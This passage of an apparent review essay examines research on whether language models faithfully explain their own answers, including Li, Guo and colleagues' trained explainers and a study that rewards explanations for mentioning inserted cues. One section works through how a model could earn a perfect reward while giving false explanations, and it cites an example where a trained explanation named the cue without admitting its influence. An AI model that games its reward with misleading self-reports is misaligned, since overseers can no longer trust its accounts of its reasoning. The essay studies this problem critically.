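The study didn't measure accuracy on the questions before and after training. The reward applied only to the explanations, but the answers come from the same weights and could have changed too. That possibility also makes the correlations less certain, because the paper describes evaluation against the trained model's current decisions in one place and against decisions collected before training in another. If the older decisions were used, the scores partly measure how well the new model explains the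 old one.

The researchers also tried training the models only to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became better at detecting influence on familiar kinds of questions, although the paper's text and tables give different figures for the improvement. Despite this improvement, the models still usually failed to mention the influence when asked to explain their answers.

### A perfect score with false explanations

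A model could earn the full reward every time while misreporting what determined its answers, because the reward depends on whether the insertion appears in the explanation, not on whether what the model writes about it is true. Suppose the model writes "My teacher's opinion did not affect my answer" whenever the teacher's opinion changes its answer, and doesn't mention the teacher otherwise. The correlation between its mentions and the teacher's influence would be 1, but every mention would be false.

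One of the paper's examples comes close to this. The question describes Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase, and asks what Remy will want to do next. The model first chose giving directions "in an organized fashion". When the researchers changed this to "in an tutorially organized fashion", the model switched to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model said in its explanation that Remy would be concise "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially", but it didn't say that the word had changed the answer, and it argued against the answer the model had given.

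The scoring can also make the opposite mistake. In another example, the inserted word was "smilingly". Before training, Qwen explained that the second sentence introduced the idea of smiling. This is a reasonable account of why the word mattered, but it received no reward. A trained version gave almost the same explanation with the exact word "smilingly" and received full marks. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be a change of wording.

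Mayne and colleagues' prediction test would catch the false statement about the teacher, because an observer who believed it would expect the model to give the same answer without the teacher's remark. But an explanation that cites the wrong factor can still pass the test. If a model relies on marital status but cites age, an observer will often predict its answer correctly when the two change together.

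### Training models to describe their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of an undefined target by asking narrow questions that an experiment can answer. They first ran the experiments on a target model, then trained a separate explainer to predict the results. The target model's weights stayed fixed, so its accuracy couldn't change. When a model "explains itself" in this study, the explainer is a further-trained copy of the target model.

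For one kind of question, the explainer had to say what a direction in the target's internal activations represents. If a direction is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The explainer received the direction as though it were a word in its input. The table gives results for explainers of Llama 3.1 8B. The first score is a language model's rating of how closely the description matches a reference. The second measures how well descriptions of complete activations, which were not used in training, predict when the target has similar activations. Both are scaled so that 100 is perfect.

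| Explainer | Match with reference | Prediction of activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (better of two versions) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, but the advantage they found seems to come from having similar internal representations. Although the copy beat a 70B model almost nine times its size, Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did about as well as the copy. The 70B model's results also support this explanation. The researchers taught one version of it to translate the target's activations into its own before training it to explain, which raised its second score from 12.6 to 33.8.

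In a test closer to what users want to know, Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict how Qwen3 8B's answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the outcome exactly in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 8.9% for Qwen without this training. When the task was to predict the effect of replacing some of Qwen's internal activations with those from a different input, the three scores were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%.

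The result for hints doesn't show that the copy can observe how the hint affected the original. The copy has nearly the same knowledge as the original, so it can often predict what the original would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. A different model would do worse simply because it gets different questions right and wrong.

Something like Theorem 2 does hold for questions of this kind. Suppose each question has one correct response in a fixed wording, and let p be the probability that the explainer gives it. The training loss L is the average of −ln p, so by Jensen's inequality

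$$\mathbb{E}[p]\;\ge\;e^{-L}$$

A loss of 0.1 on new questions, for example, means the explainer gives the correct response at least 90% of the time. This bound doesn't depend on an unknown minimum loss, because a perfect explainer would have a loss of zero. But it covers only an average over similar questions. It also applies only where an experiment has already defined the correct response, so it can't be used for an open-ended account of why the model gave its answer.

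A user who can query the model can test a single case by deleting the hint and running the model again. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, this shows whether the hint changed the answer, regardless of the explanation. Li and colleagues likewise recommend checking these descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.
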